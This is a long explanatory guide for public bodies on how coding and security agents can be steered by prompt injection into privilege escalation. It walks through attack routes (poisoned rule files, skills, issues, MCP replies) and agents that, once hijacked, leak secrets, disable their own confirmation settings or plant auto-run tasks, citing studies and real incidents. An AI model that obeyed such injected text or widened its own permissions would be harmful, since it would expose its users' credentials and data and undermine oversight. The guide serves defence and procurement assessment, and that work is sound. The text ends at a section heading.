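# How public bodies can assess AI coding and security assistants for prompt injection and privilege escalation

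## What are coding and security assistants, and why can hostile text steer them?

A coding assistant is an AI product that helps write software. It may suggest the next line or carry out a whole task, such as finding a bug, fixing it and submitting the fix for review. A security assistant is an AI product that reviews code for flaws, triages alerts, investigates incidents or carries out responses. Both are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Public bodies are buying both kinds of assistant, and some will connect them to systems that hold personal records or run public services.

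Two threats bear on that purchase. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. *Privilege escalation* is gaining the ability to do something one's own permissions do not allow. The two have little to do with each other in a plain chatbot, because an attacker who steers it mostly gets a strange answer. But an attacker who steers an assistant that can run commands can make it act with the permissions of whoever started it.

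### From suggesting a line to running a command

The oldest of these products complete code. The first version of GitHub Copilot read the text around the programmer's cursor and suggested a continuation, which the programmer accepted or ignored. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude came next. A developer describes a problem, reads the reply and pastes in whatever looks useful. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates completion to 2020–2022, chat to 2022–2024 and agents to the years since. Completion and chat can both produce harmful code, but a person has to accept it or paste it in before it can run.

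A coding agent is a coding assistant that can itself edit files, run commands and call other services, which takes that person out of most steps. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's agent mode, Aider and Devin. On a laptop, an agent typically starts in the developer's project folder with the developer's own permissions. Anthropic describes its agent's reach in *How Claude Code works*: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Recent versions of Claude Code also start interactive sessions in an automatic approval mode, in which a model rather than the developer decides whether most proposed actions may run.

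The same kind of agent can work in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases code. There, a pull request (a proposed change to the code) starts the agent without a person operating it. On a public project, almost anyone can submit a pull request, and the pipeline often holds credentials that belong to the whole organisation. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives claude-code-action and Copilot's review function as examples of such agents.

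Some security assistants also work on code, such as bots that check pull requests for vulnerabilities inside a build pipeline. Others help the analysts who monitor an organisation's networks. Microsoft's Security Copilot, for instance, summarises incidents and helps to triage alerts.

A product's name is therefore a poor guide to what a public body is getting. The name "Copilot" has covered a completion tool, an agent and a reviewer. Claude Code runs the same loop in a terminal, a code editor, Slack and a build pipeline. A flaw that annoys a developer in one of these could expose release credentials in another. An assessment has to start from what the product can do in the configuration the body will use.

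### One harmless request, followed through

A coding or security assistant has four main parts. The model generates text. The harness is the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Tools are the operations that the harness offers, such as running a command or searching the web. An organisation can add more tools through MCP servers, which are helper programs that use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let a tool act on other systems.

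Suppose a developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how Codex handles this request.

The model never receives the developer's sentence alone. The harness first puts together a list, which contains:

- the general instructions that come with the product;
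- descriptions of the available tools, including any that MCP servers supply;
- a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission;
- any standing instructions that the developer or the project has configured;
- a note of the current folder, and last of all the request itself.

Each message in the list has a role, which marks how much weight its content should have. OpenAI's server arranges everything into one prompt and converts it into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one.

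The model then outputs a tool call, in this case a structured request to print the README. The model cannot open a file itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model might next call for an edit, then for another look at the file. This continues until it outputs a message instead of a tool call, telling the developer that the diagram is there.

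Nothing went wrong, but the developer may not know who wrote that README. Its text entered the model's input without the developer typing it or necessarily reading it, and any sentence in it addressed to AI assistants would have entered too. Each new prompt in the loop begins with the whole previous prompt, so text that the agent reads early remains in the input at later steps, at least until the harness condenses a long conversation into a summary.

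Test results, web pages, bug reports and replies from MCP servers enter the same way. Some outside text enters even before the developer's request, including tool descriptions written by an MCP server's author and any instruction file for coding agents in the repository, commonly AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

To add a diagram, an agent needs permission only to read and write in one folder. The agent's *authority* is everything it can read, change or send at that moment, including through any credentials it can reach, and it is usually much broader than the task requires. A developer's laptop tends to hold keys to code repositories and cloud accounts, and an agent that runs under the developer's account can use them unless something stops it.

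### Injection, escalation and a compiler at Tymshare

Prompt injection is *direct* when the person using the system supplies the text, as when a member of the public tries to get a council's chatbot to ignore its instructions. It is *indirect* when the text is in material the assistant reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

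Indirect injection is the larger worry for a public body that buys coding agents. The staff who type the requests are bound by the body's contracts and disciplinary rules, but the body has no such control over whoever wrote the files, bug reports and web pages that the agent reads.

Injection also differs from a *jailbreak*, in which someone tries to get past the safety behaviour trained into a model, for example to get help with a crime. An assistant that resists jailbreaks may still follow injected instructions. These may ask for something it does every day, like reading a file or sending a message, which is harmful in this case because of who asked for it.

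Traditional privilege escalation exploits a broken access check, such as a bug that lets an ordinary account act as an administrator. An attacker who injects instructions into an agent can gain privileges even when the access checks work correctly. For example, suppose a stranger can file bug reports on a public project but do nothing else. A developer asks the agent to look into one of the reports, and the agent follows instructions hidden in it and reads a private file. The operating system allows this because the agent is using the developer's account, which has permission to read the file.

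Norm Hardy named this pattern in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, so that it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

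Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. Having the compiler check file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters", the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

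His solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not provide one, so the trick would fail without any check by the compiler.

A coding agent has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. OWASP describes pipeline agents as confused deputies because a stranger's pull request can make them act using the organisation's secrets. A coding agent can also follow instructions contained in the code or text it is working on, whereas the source code that Hardy's compiler translated could not control where the compiler wrote its output.

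### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and programmers used to build queries by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. A carefully written input could end the intended value early and add another command. The database received one string and had no way to distinguish the programmer's text from the visitor's.

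The standard repair is the parameterised query:

```sql
SELECT name, grade FROM staff WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends this line to the database and sends the value for the question mark separately. The structure of the command is fixed before the database uses the value. If a visitor types an entire SQL command into the surname box, the database searches for a member of staff with that text as a surname and finds nobody.

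David C argues that a language model has no equivalent of the question mark that keeps data separate from instructions in an SQL query. The product maker's instructions, the developer's request and a stranger's bug report all arrive as tokens in one sequence, and the model processes them all the same way, by predicting the next token. He regards the defences now under development (detecting injections, marking the data for the model, training the model to prefer real instructions) as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike Hardy's deputy, which a redesign could make less confused. He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, mainly through safeguards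 outside the model, and to consider that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

He argues from how the machinery works and claims only a "good chance" that no full repair will come. A fair objection is that the sequence is not completely uniform, because the harness labels each message with its role, and an outsider who can only write a bug report cannot choose the label. Researchers have even proposed adding a role signal to every token. These labels help, but a label is one more input to the model's prediction, and strong wording elsewhere in the sequence can outweigh it, whereas the question mark in the query never competes with the visitor's text in that way.

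### The instruction hierarchy

The most developed attempt to make the labels determine which instructions a model follows is the *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They drew nearly the opposite lesson from SQL injection. They argued that computing had solved such problems with levels of privilege, whereas a language model treated every instruction as if it came from the most privileged part of an operating system. They therefore ranked the system message, which sets up the application, above the user's message, and the user's message above whatever tools return.

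They built training examples in which the sources conflict. Where a lower-ranked instruction clashed with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. Where the instructions were compatible, as when a user asks a sales bot to reply in Spanish, they trained it to comply. They decided against teaching the model never to follow lower-ranked text because that would have made it much less useful.

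OpenAI later put a rank for developers between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a procedure. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that the source at rank *i* would accept, then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

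Each source may narrow the choices that the sources above it left open, and the model should ignore any demand that would leave no choice.

Read literally, this rule means an assistant should follow any instruction in a tool's output that doesn't contradict a higher-ranked message. If no such message forbids sending a copy of the file to a third party, the assistant could do so because a bug report contains that instruction. Wallace and colleagues closed that gap by treating unrelated instructions as ones to ignore. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, goes further by giving tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them.

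In software work, though, developers routinely ask agents to take directions from text that somebody else wrote, for example to fix the problem described in a bug report or to install a program by following its README. The agent must follow the directions that serve the task and refuse the rest, but both kinds sit in the same file with no label to separate them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes two errors. The model may treat untrusted content as an instruction rather than as data, or it may let that content override a higher-priority constraint.

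What happens at that moment depends on training. The harness sets the label on each message in ordinary code, and the model cannot change it, but no code makes the model defer to the label. Training only makes deference more likely in situations that resemble the training examples, and nothing computes the sets in the formula while the agent is running. An operating system that denies an account access to a file will keep denying it however persuasive the request, because the check ignores the request's wording. A model has no such separate check, only the wording. OpenAI concedes in the *Model Spec* that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, which is normal for a training target but would be alarming in the manual for an access-control system. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls it "idealized" to think that a benign system message should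 be enough to defeat an injection.

People who do this training reply that it works better than such criticism suggests. Guo and colleagues trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini, against an attacking model that kept revising its attempts. They then hired 127 people to break it and offered cash bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and on 11.7% against the retrained one, or 7.1% when a second check screened its answers. The tasks were simple conflicts, such as guarding a PIN, and a long session of software work gives an attacker more opportunities. Even so, a drop of two thirds against motivated attackers is a real improvement, and a body choosing between otherwise similar products should prefer the one with the more resistant model.

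A success rate is an average over the attacks that somebody tried, so a two-thirds drop does not mean that two thirds of the vulnerability is gone. Real attackers can keep trying. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the retrained model succeeded, but the hired attackers made about 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7% of tasks. Attackers can also adapt to the model. The same model got a perfect score on OpenAI's fixed set of injection tests, but when Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate started low and rose as training continued. Wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so attackers need not find new wording for each victim.

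Parameterised queries don't always prevent SQL injection, mostly because programmers forget to use them. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described, because few websites had dealt with it. But a reviewer can search a program for queries that aren't parameterised, and once someone fixes a query, it stays fixed whatever a visitor types. By contrast, nobody can yet list the attacks that would succeed against a language model, even after a month of testing has shown which ones failed.

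## How does hostile text reach a coding assistant?

A public body can list the places where an attacker could put hostile text, even though nobody can list all the wordings that would work on a model. The table below orders these places roughly from easiest to hardest for an attacker to use. The order is rough because anyone can publish a package or a plugin, but getting somebody to install it is harder.

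| Entry point | Who can write there | When the assistant takes it in |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and online documentation | Anyone who can publish a page | When it searches the web or opens a link during a task |
| Issues, comments and messages | On a public project, anyone with an account | When somebody asks it to deal with one, or a connected service returns one |
| Files in a cloned repository | The project's owner, contributors whose changes the owner accepts, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts | When the developer opens the folder, or when a task leads to the file |
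| Shared rule files and skills | Anyone who can publish a text file that developers will download | Usually at the start of a session or task, as guidance to follow |
| Packages | The publisher, or whoever steals the publisher's credentials | When it installs or inspects them; their code may also run on installation |
| Plugins and MCP servers | Whoever writes them or controls their updates | Tool descriptions at the start, replies at every use |

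### Web pages, issues and messages

Coding agents look things up on the web while they work, for example to find out what an error message means. An attacker can put text on a web page without having an account with the victim or even knowing who the victim is. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor before version 2.0 in which instructions hidden on a website could lead the agent to run commands on the developer's machine without approval. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-31854 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

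Issues are the bug reports and feature requests that people file on a project's page. The agent often reads them through an MCP server that connects it to GitHub, the largest host of shared code. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack by this route that works like the earlier bug report example, except that the agent also exposes the private files in its reply or in a pull request. The user sees no confirmation request because the agent's settings already allow it to read files.

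Chat and email can also carry hostile text once somebody connects them to the assistant. Another Cursor flaw (CVE-2025-54135) let a single unread message in a public Slack channel take control of the agent when a developer asked for a summary of the channel. If a public body runs an open issue tracker or publishes an address for reporting security flaws, strangers can send text to any agent that reads what arrives.

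### Files in a cloned repository

Cloning a repository copies the whole project onto the developer's machine, and any file in it may contain text meant for an assistant. Even a filename can carry such text. Windsurf, another code editor with an agent, added filenames to the model's prompt, and instructions in one could make it leak data (CVE-2025-36730). AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin about two of Amazon's own coding products, warns that invisible characters could disguise the commands in a malicious file, so a reviewer who opened it might see nothing odd. AWS adds that the developer had to have a chat session open and access the malicious file intentionally. This requirement offers limited protection, since people use these products to look through unfamiliar files.

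Some repository attacks hardly involve the model. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2025-65099) in which a poisoned configuration file ran code before the developer saw the trust prompt, the dialog for confirming that a folder's files can be trusted. Nobody had typed a request yet, so a model that was better at refusing injected instructions would not have helped. A flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-62222) involved both the model and the configuration. Text in the source files caused the assistant to change the editor's settings, and the editor then approved terminal commands automatically.

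*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how an attack's success rate varies with the task the developer assigns. The researchers planted code in each of 20 real projects to send a secret to a server they controlled. They then had Codex, running the model GPT-5.4 without human approval, carry out four ordinary tasks. Across 1,920 runs, the secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, 24.9% when it was to install and build the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug.

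The agents usually read the poisoned file both when installing and when running tests. During installation, they treated configuration files as something to inspect and warned the user in 30.9% of runs. During testing, they mistook the planted code for part of the test setup and warned the user in only 8.2% of runs. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. In a smaller comparison of products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best.

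Zhu and colleagues planted code rather than text addressed to a model, and a developer who ran those tests by hand would also have run the planted code. Their figures therefore measure how often an agent fails to catch a poisoned project, not how often text can persuade an agent to do something.

### A repository with no malicious code in it

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates an attack that uses a normal-looking repository with no malicious code in it. Hall and Engelbrecht published the demonstration in June 2026 for 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. The agent, which eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* identifies as Claude Code, followed the project's setup instructions and met an error. In handling it as it would any other error, the agent fetched a command from a record in the internet's domain name system and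 ran it. This gave the attacker remote control of the machine through the developer's account.

Hall and Engelbrecht point out that code review, scanners and the agent itself would all have missed the command, because it arrived only at run time. A clean scan covers files as they were when scanned and cannot cover what they later lead an agent to download. If a supplier says it scans all repositories for hostile content, the public body still needs to know what happens when the agent fetches something new and tries to run it.

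It is debatable whether an attack like this counts as prompt injection. Hall and Engelbrecht call it that, though each step looks like routine setup work. Willison (2026) discusses a case involving a website that raised the same question, in which an agent in an automatic approval mode started a malware process. The approving model let the process start, then blocked the command meant to stop it. A reader objected that the agent had never followed malicious instructions from the site. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack". The distinction matters to a buyer because a supplier could truthfully report that its model ignores injected instructions, while an attacker could still exploit the agent's normal helpfulness to cause damage.

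### Rule files, skills and the AIShellJack study

Rule files tell an agent how to work on a project, such as which libraries to use and how to name things. Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. Writing good ones takes effort, so developers download other people's. Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that publishing a skill takes one text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review.

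The same team had already tested poisoned rule files in *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Their testing framework, AIShellJack, has 314 attack cases covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they are at work on a system. The researchers put each attack instruction into an otherwise ordinary rule file, opened a real project in the editor and asked the assistant to refactor the code (tidy it without changing what it does) according to the rules. They then logged which commands the assistant ran.

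The paper reports tests of mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. On one TypeScript project, the hostile instructions succeeded in 83.4% of cases when Cursor chose the model and 69.1% when it used Claude 4 Sonnet. They succeeded less often against Copilot, at 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper gives 76.8% in one place and 73.9% in another. Across five projects, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% when Cursor chose the model.

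The breakdown by goal comes only from Cursor with automatic model choice, averaged over the five projects:

| Attacker's goal | Cases per project | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery (mapping the system) | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact (damage or disruption) | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and control | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collection of data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Execution | 30 | 75.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 38 | 71.5% |
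| Credential access | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defence evasion | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence (staying on the machine) | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 9 | 55.6% |

The top and bottom rows are based on very few cases. Exfiltration was the least successful goal, but Maloyan and Namiot's survey misreports it as the most successful, at 84%, and persistence as the least, at 41%. Those two figures are the highest and lowest rates across products, models and projects, not the rates for those goals.

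Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, and their setup favoured the attacker in some ways. Both editors ran every command without asking, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant ran a matching command, even if the command didn't finish its work. In a sample checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes had been carried out completely. But the researchers wrote the instructions in plain language, and a real attacker could disguise them or keep refining them. Wording made a large difference. On a subset of 20 cases, the standard framing succeeded 15 times, while one weaker framing succeeded once and another never did.

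How the developer phrased the request hardly mattered. The attack succeeded 15 to 19 times out of 20 for each of five different requests. This need not conflict with the large differences between tasks that Zhu and colleagues found, because the entry points differ. The assistant found and used the rule file whatever the job was, whereas code planted in a test file does harm only if something runs the tests.

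Removing the assistant's access to the terminal did not solve the problem either. In a further round, Liu and colleagues reworded the instructions so that the assistant would write the harmful commands into the project's source code. It did so in 277 of 314 cases, and the commands would run the next time the developer started the program.

All of this concerns models from 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the study on newer ones. Liu and colleagues' 2026 article restates the old results without new tests. The nearest later figures come from different experiments, and they point in different directions:

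- *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 cases with instructions in emails, files and web pages. They succeeded on 23.3% of attempts against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. That is seven cases against five, so the gap between the products means little, and Claude Code also got noticeably less of its real work done.
- Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested 2,826 malicious skills on two agents that were available to staff at Transurban, a toll-road operator. Google's Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command in about 96% of runs and Alibaba's Qwen Code in 72–74%. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 2% of runs.

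The difference may be because a developer installs a skill for the agent to follow, whereas the agent merely happens to read an email. Training a model to distrust tool output does little about text that the user has, in effect, endorsed. The Qwen figure is also somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues labelled the runs by majority vote among three judge models, and on the Qwen runs the judges agreed no more often than chance would predict, although the final labels matched a human check well.

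Malicious skills exist outside the laboratory, but estimates of how common they are depend on what is counted. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registry and found critical security problems in 13.4%. Another team, whose work Yang and colleagues cite, examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or fewer than one in 600. Both figures can be correct because Snyk's includes serious flaws of any kind, not only verified malicious behaviour. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, 91% of the malicious skills that Snyk confirmed combined prompt injection with ordinary malware.

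Existing scanners are poorly suited to finding hostile text in skill files. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that these tools look for dangerous patterns in source code, while a skill file is mostly English prose. This weakness differs from the one 0DIN exposed, because here the hostile text is in the file but the scanner isn't built to interpret it.

### Packages, plugins and MCP servers

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a project depends on. Installing one can run its code immediately, so an attacker who gets a bad package installed doesn't need to persuade a model to do anything else. The assistant may still choose the package itself. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned rule files could make many agents pick an attacker's package over the legitimate one.

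An attacker can put hostile text in an MCP server's tool descriptions and in every reply the server sends. A legitimate server can also pass on hostile text written by someone else, as with the GitHub issues above. When Cursor 1.7 or earlier connected to an untrusted server, an attacker could also impersonate that server during the exchange and inject commands (CVE-2025-61591).

Plugins extend the assistant or the editor around it, and organisations often keep a list of the ones staff may use. Reviewing a plugin helps only if the product then installs the reviewed version. Plugin4Shell, a case from September 2026, was a failure to verify this. Checking that a plugin's name is on the approved list is not enough. The product can verify the version with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if they change. A body that approves plugins should find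 out whether the product checks the hash at installation and at every update.

A hash has its own limit: it shows that two copies are the same, and the reviewed copy may itself be bad.

### Attacks on real victims

Apart from the skills in public registries, the examples above are all demonstrations, laboratory tests or reports of flaws. Three other incidents affected software that people were using. In all three, the attacker first got in with a credential, and the AI assistant was involved only afterwards.

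That is weak evidence that indirect injection rarely happens in practice. An agent that follows injected instructions acts through the developer's account, so the logs may show only the developer reading a file or sending data, and some victims may never find out. But the incidents do show that a public body could choose an injection-resistant model and still be compromised by an attack that uses its coding assistant.

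Amazon Q is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and an extension adds it to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS (2025), an attacker with an access token committed malicious code to the extension's public repository in July 2025, and the code went out automatically in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to its services or to customers' systems.

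AWS's bulletin describes malicious code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), citing a 404 Media interview with someone who claimed responsibility, reports that the planted material was a prompt designed to make the assistant wipe data. That person claimed to have received administrator credentials after submitting a pull request. So the attacker intended to use prompt injection to cause damage but did not gain access through it. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though that is not the number of people who received the malicious version.

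A hash check on the plugin would not have caught this, because the attacker's text was in the official release.

In August 2025, attackers stole a token for publishing packages of Nx, a popular tool for building software, and used it to release malicious versions. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, traces the theft to an "injection vulnerability" in the project's build pipeline, an older kind of flaw unrelated to language models. The malicious versions stayed up for four hours according to Strumpflohner, and for just over five according to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*.

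The malicious code ran as soon as someone installed the package. It collected credentials and, as OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) records, posted them to GitHub under the victim's account. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports the loss of thousands of developer credentials. The malware also checked whether the machine had command-line agents for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q to use in searching for secrets. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and data theft.

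The attacker's code was already running on the machine and could instruct an agent just as the developer would. This was not indirect prompt injection, because no assistant came across hostile text while doing its work. Better separation of instructions from data would have made no difference, since the instructions came through the channel meant for the user.

The Miasma worm, a program that spreads by itself, was active from late May 2026. Dataminr (2026) links it to the disabling of 73 Microsoft repositories on GitHub and to the compromise of 32 packages from Red Hat and 57 others. Tenable's *What the Miasma Campaign Reveals About the New Supply Chain Threat Model* traces the outbreak to one developer's stolen credential, which had been in criminals' logs for seven weeks.

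According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, on 3 June the attacker pushed a change to five related public repositories under a routine title about updating dependencies. The change updated no dependencies. Instead, it added a malicious program and set it to start automatically through five developer tools, including Claude Code. Tenable dates the files aimed at AI assistants to 5 June. On 9 June, somebody published what appears to be the worm's full code. Dataminr counts 15 coding agents among the worm's targets.

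In the mechanism that SafeDep describes, a tool's configuration starts a program automatically. This is not prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on a model following hostile text. It is closer to the Claude Code flaw in which a configuration file ran code before the trust prompt appeared. It remains unclear whether Miasma also carried text addressed to the models. The worm's packages carried valid certificates of origin, at what Tenable describes as the highest tier of supply-chain verification. Those certificates record which build system produced a package, and the attacker had used the genuine one.

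## How does an injected instruction acquire more authority than its author has?

In the simplest case, the attack needs no software fault. The assistant runs with the developer's permissions, so anyone who manages to steer it can use them, as the stranger with the bug report did in the earlier example. The supplier has nothing to patch, and a public body may find no entry in a vulnerability catalogue. The body has to work out its own exposure by listing what the assistant could do if it were following somebody else's instructions.

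### Listing the authority on one laptop

The list should start from the account that runs the assistant, because the operating system does not limit access according to the task. An item belongs on the list if a program started by the developer could use it right now without anyone typing a password or touching a security key, however unlikely the assistant is to need it.

| Item | Where to look | What somebody steering the assistant could do |
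|---|---|---|
| Files | The project folder, other projects, the home folder, shared drives | Read personal data; change code that the developer will later run or release |
| Keys and passwords | Key files, settings files, unlocked password stores | Push code under the developer's name; log in to servers |
| Cloud tokens | Login files that cloud tools leave behind | Copy a database; start or delete services |
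| Open sessions | The browser, chat, email, the assistant's own login | Act as the developer on any site that still accepts the session |
| Connected tools | MCP servers and plugins | Use whatever access each one holds |
| Internal network | The office network or VPN | Contact systems that outsiders cannot reach |

Some of these items are easy to miss because nobody put them there on purpose. Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, saves its login token in a file. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-11931* (2026), versions before 0.11.133 on macOS and Linux let other users and programs on the same machine read that file. A second assistant on that machine could have read Kiro's token.

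Open sessions matter because a website that has checked a password and a second factor usually won't ask again for some time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a US government team's test of ChatGPT Agent, a general assistant that operates a computer. The testers found two conventional security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, they could control the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other sites the user had logged in to. The combined attack worked about half the time.

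Access to the internal network deserves its own row even when the assistant has no passwords for the systems on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and gave OpenAI's models a connection to it but no domain credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research systems in every run they completed.

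AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test therefore doesn't show that a line in a bug report could make a deployed assistant do the same. The faster model also needed a median of 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team some time to notice. Still, a public body can no longer assume that a network connection alone is harmless.

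The finished list is easier to use if it records separately what the assistant can read, what it can change and where it can send information. A leak requires a confidential source the assistant can read and an outlet, meaning a place it can write to that outsiders can see. An assistant with five such sources and four outlets has 20 possible leak paths. A fifth outlet adds five more, but whoever approves it will probably think of it as one small permission.

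### Reading across projects with the reviewer's account

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where organisations store code, run build pipelines and write internal wikis. It divides work into projects and lets administrators decide who can see each one. Microsoft also provides an MCP server that lets coding agents use the service with the logged-in user's permissions.

Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes how researchers crossed from one project to another through an MCP server. The attacker in their demonstration had access to only one project and opened an ordinary-looking pull request there. Its description contained instructions that the web page did not display but the MCP server passed to the agent. When a reviewer asked the agent to review the pull request, the agent opened a pipeline in a second project, which the reviewer could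 see but the attacker could not. It then fetched confidential wiki pages and posted their contents as a reply on the attacker's pull request.

Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. The server applied it to the wiki and pipeline tools but not to the tool that returned pull request descriptions. Applying it there too would help, though the researchers said that spotlighting only makes injection harder. Underhill reports that Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the finding.

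Many public bodies rely on this kind of separation between projects. A department might give each contractor access to one project and give a few senior staff access to all of them to review everyone's work. This keeps the projects separate while people do the reviewing. Once a senior reviewer uses an agent, any contractor who can open a pull request can put text in front of an agent that can read every project. The logs won't obviously look wrong afterwards, because each action came from an account that had permission to take it.

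### Changing the settings that hold the assistant back

The Azure attack used the reviewer's existing permissions, but some assistants have also been able to widen their own. The best-known case is a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025. Copilot could edit a project's settings file without asking, and one of the settings turned off confirmation for its later actions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected text could make Copilot change that setting and then run commands. The other Copilot flaw described earlier, CVE-2025-62222, followed the same pattern, so fixing one instance did not remove the weakness.

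Kiro had a related flaw in 2026 that did not involve the assistant's permissions. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) explains that versions before 0.11 did not sufficiently restrict where the file-writing tool could write. Injected instructions could make it write to files that the editor treats as tasks to run when somebody opens the folder. The assistant never had to ask to run a command, because the editor ran it later. The only remedy AWS offered was to upgrade. According to SentinelOne, a security company, such a command could then reach source code, credentials and cloud tokens, and provide a way into the systems developers use.

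In both products, permission to write a file became permission to run a command. Suppliers and users tend to regard writing files as fairly safe, and an agent that cannot edit files is of little use for writing software. But some files in a project folder control what programs do, including editor settings, task definitions, test configuration and the instruction files that the agent loads next time. A supplier should be able to say which of these its assistant can change without a person's approval. If the list is incomplete, confirmation dialogs for commands offer less protection than they appear to, because the dangerous step happens without one.

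### From a public comment to a pipeline's credentials

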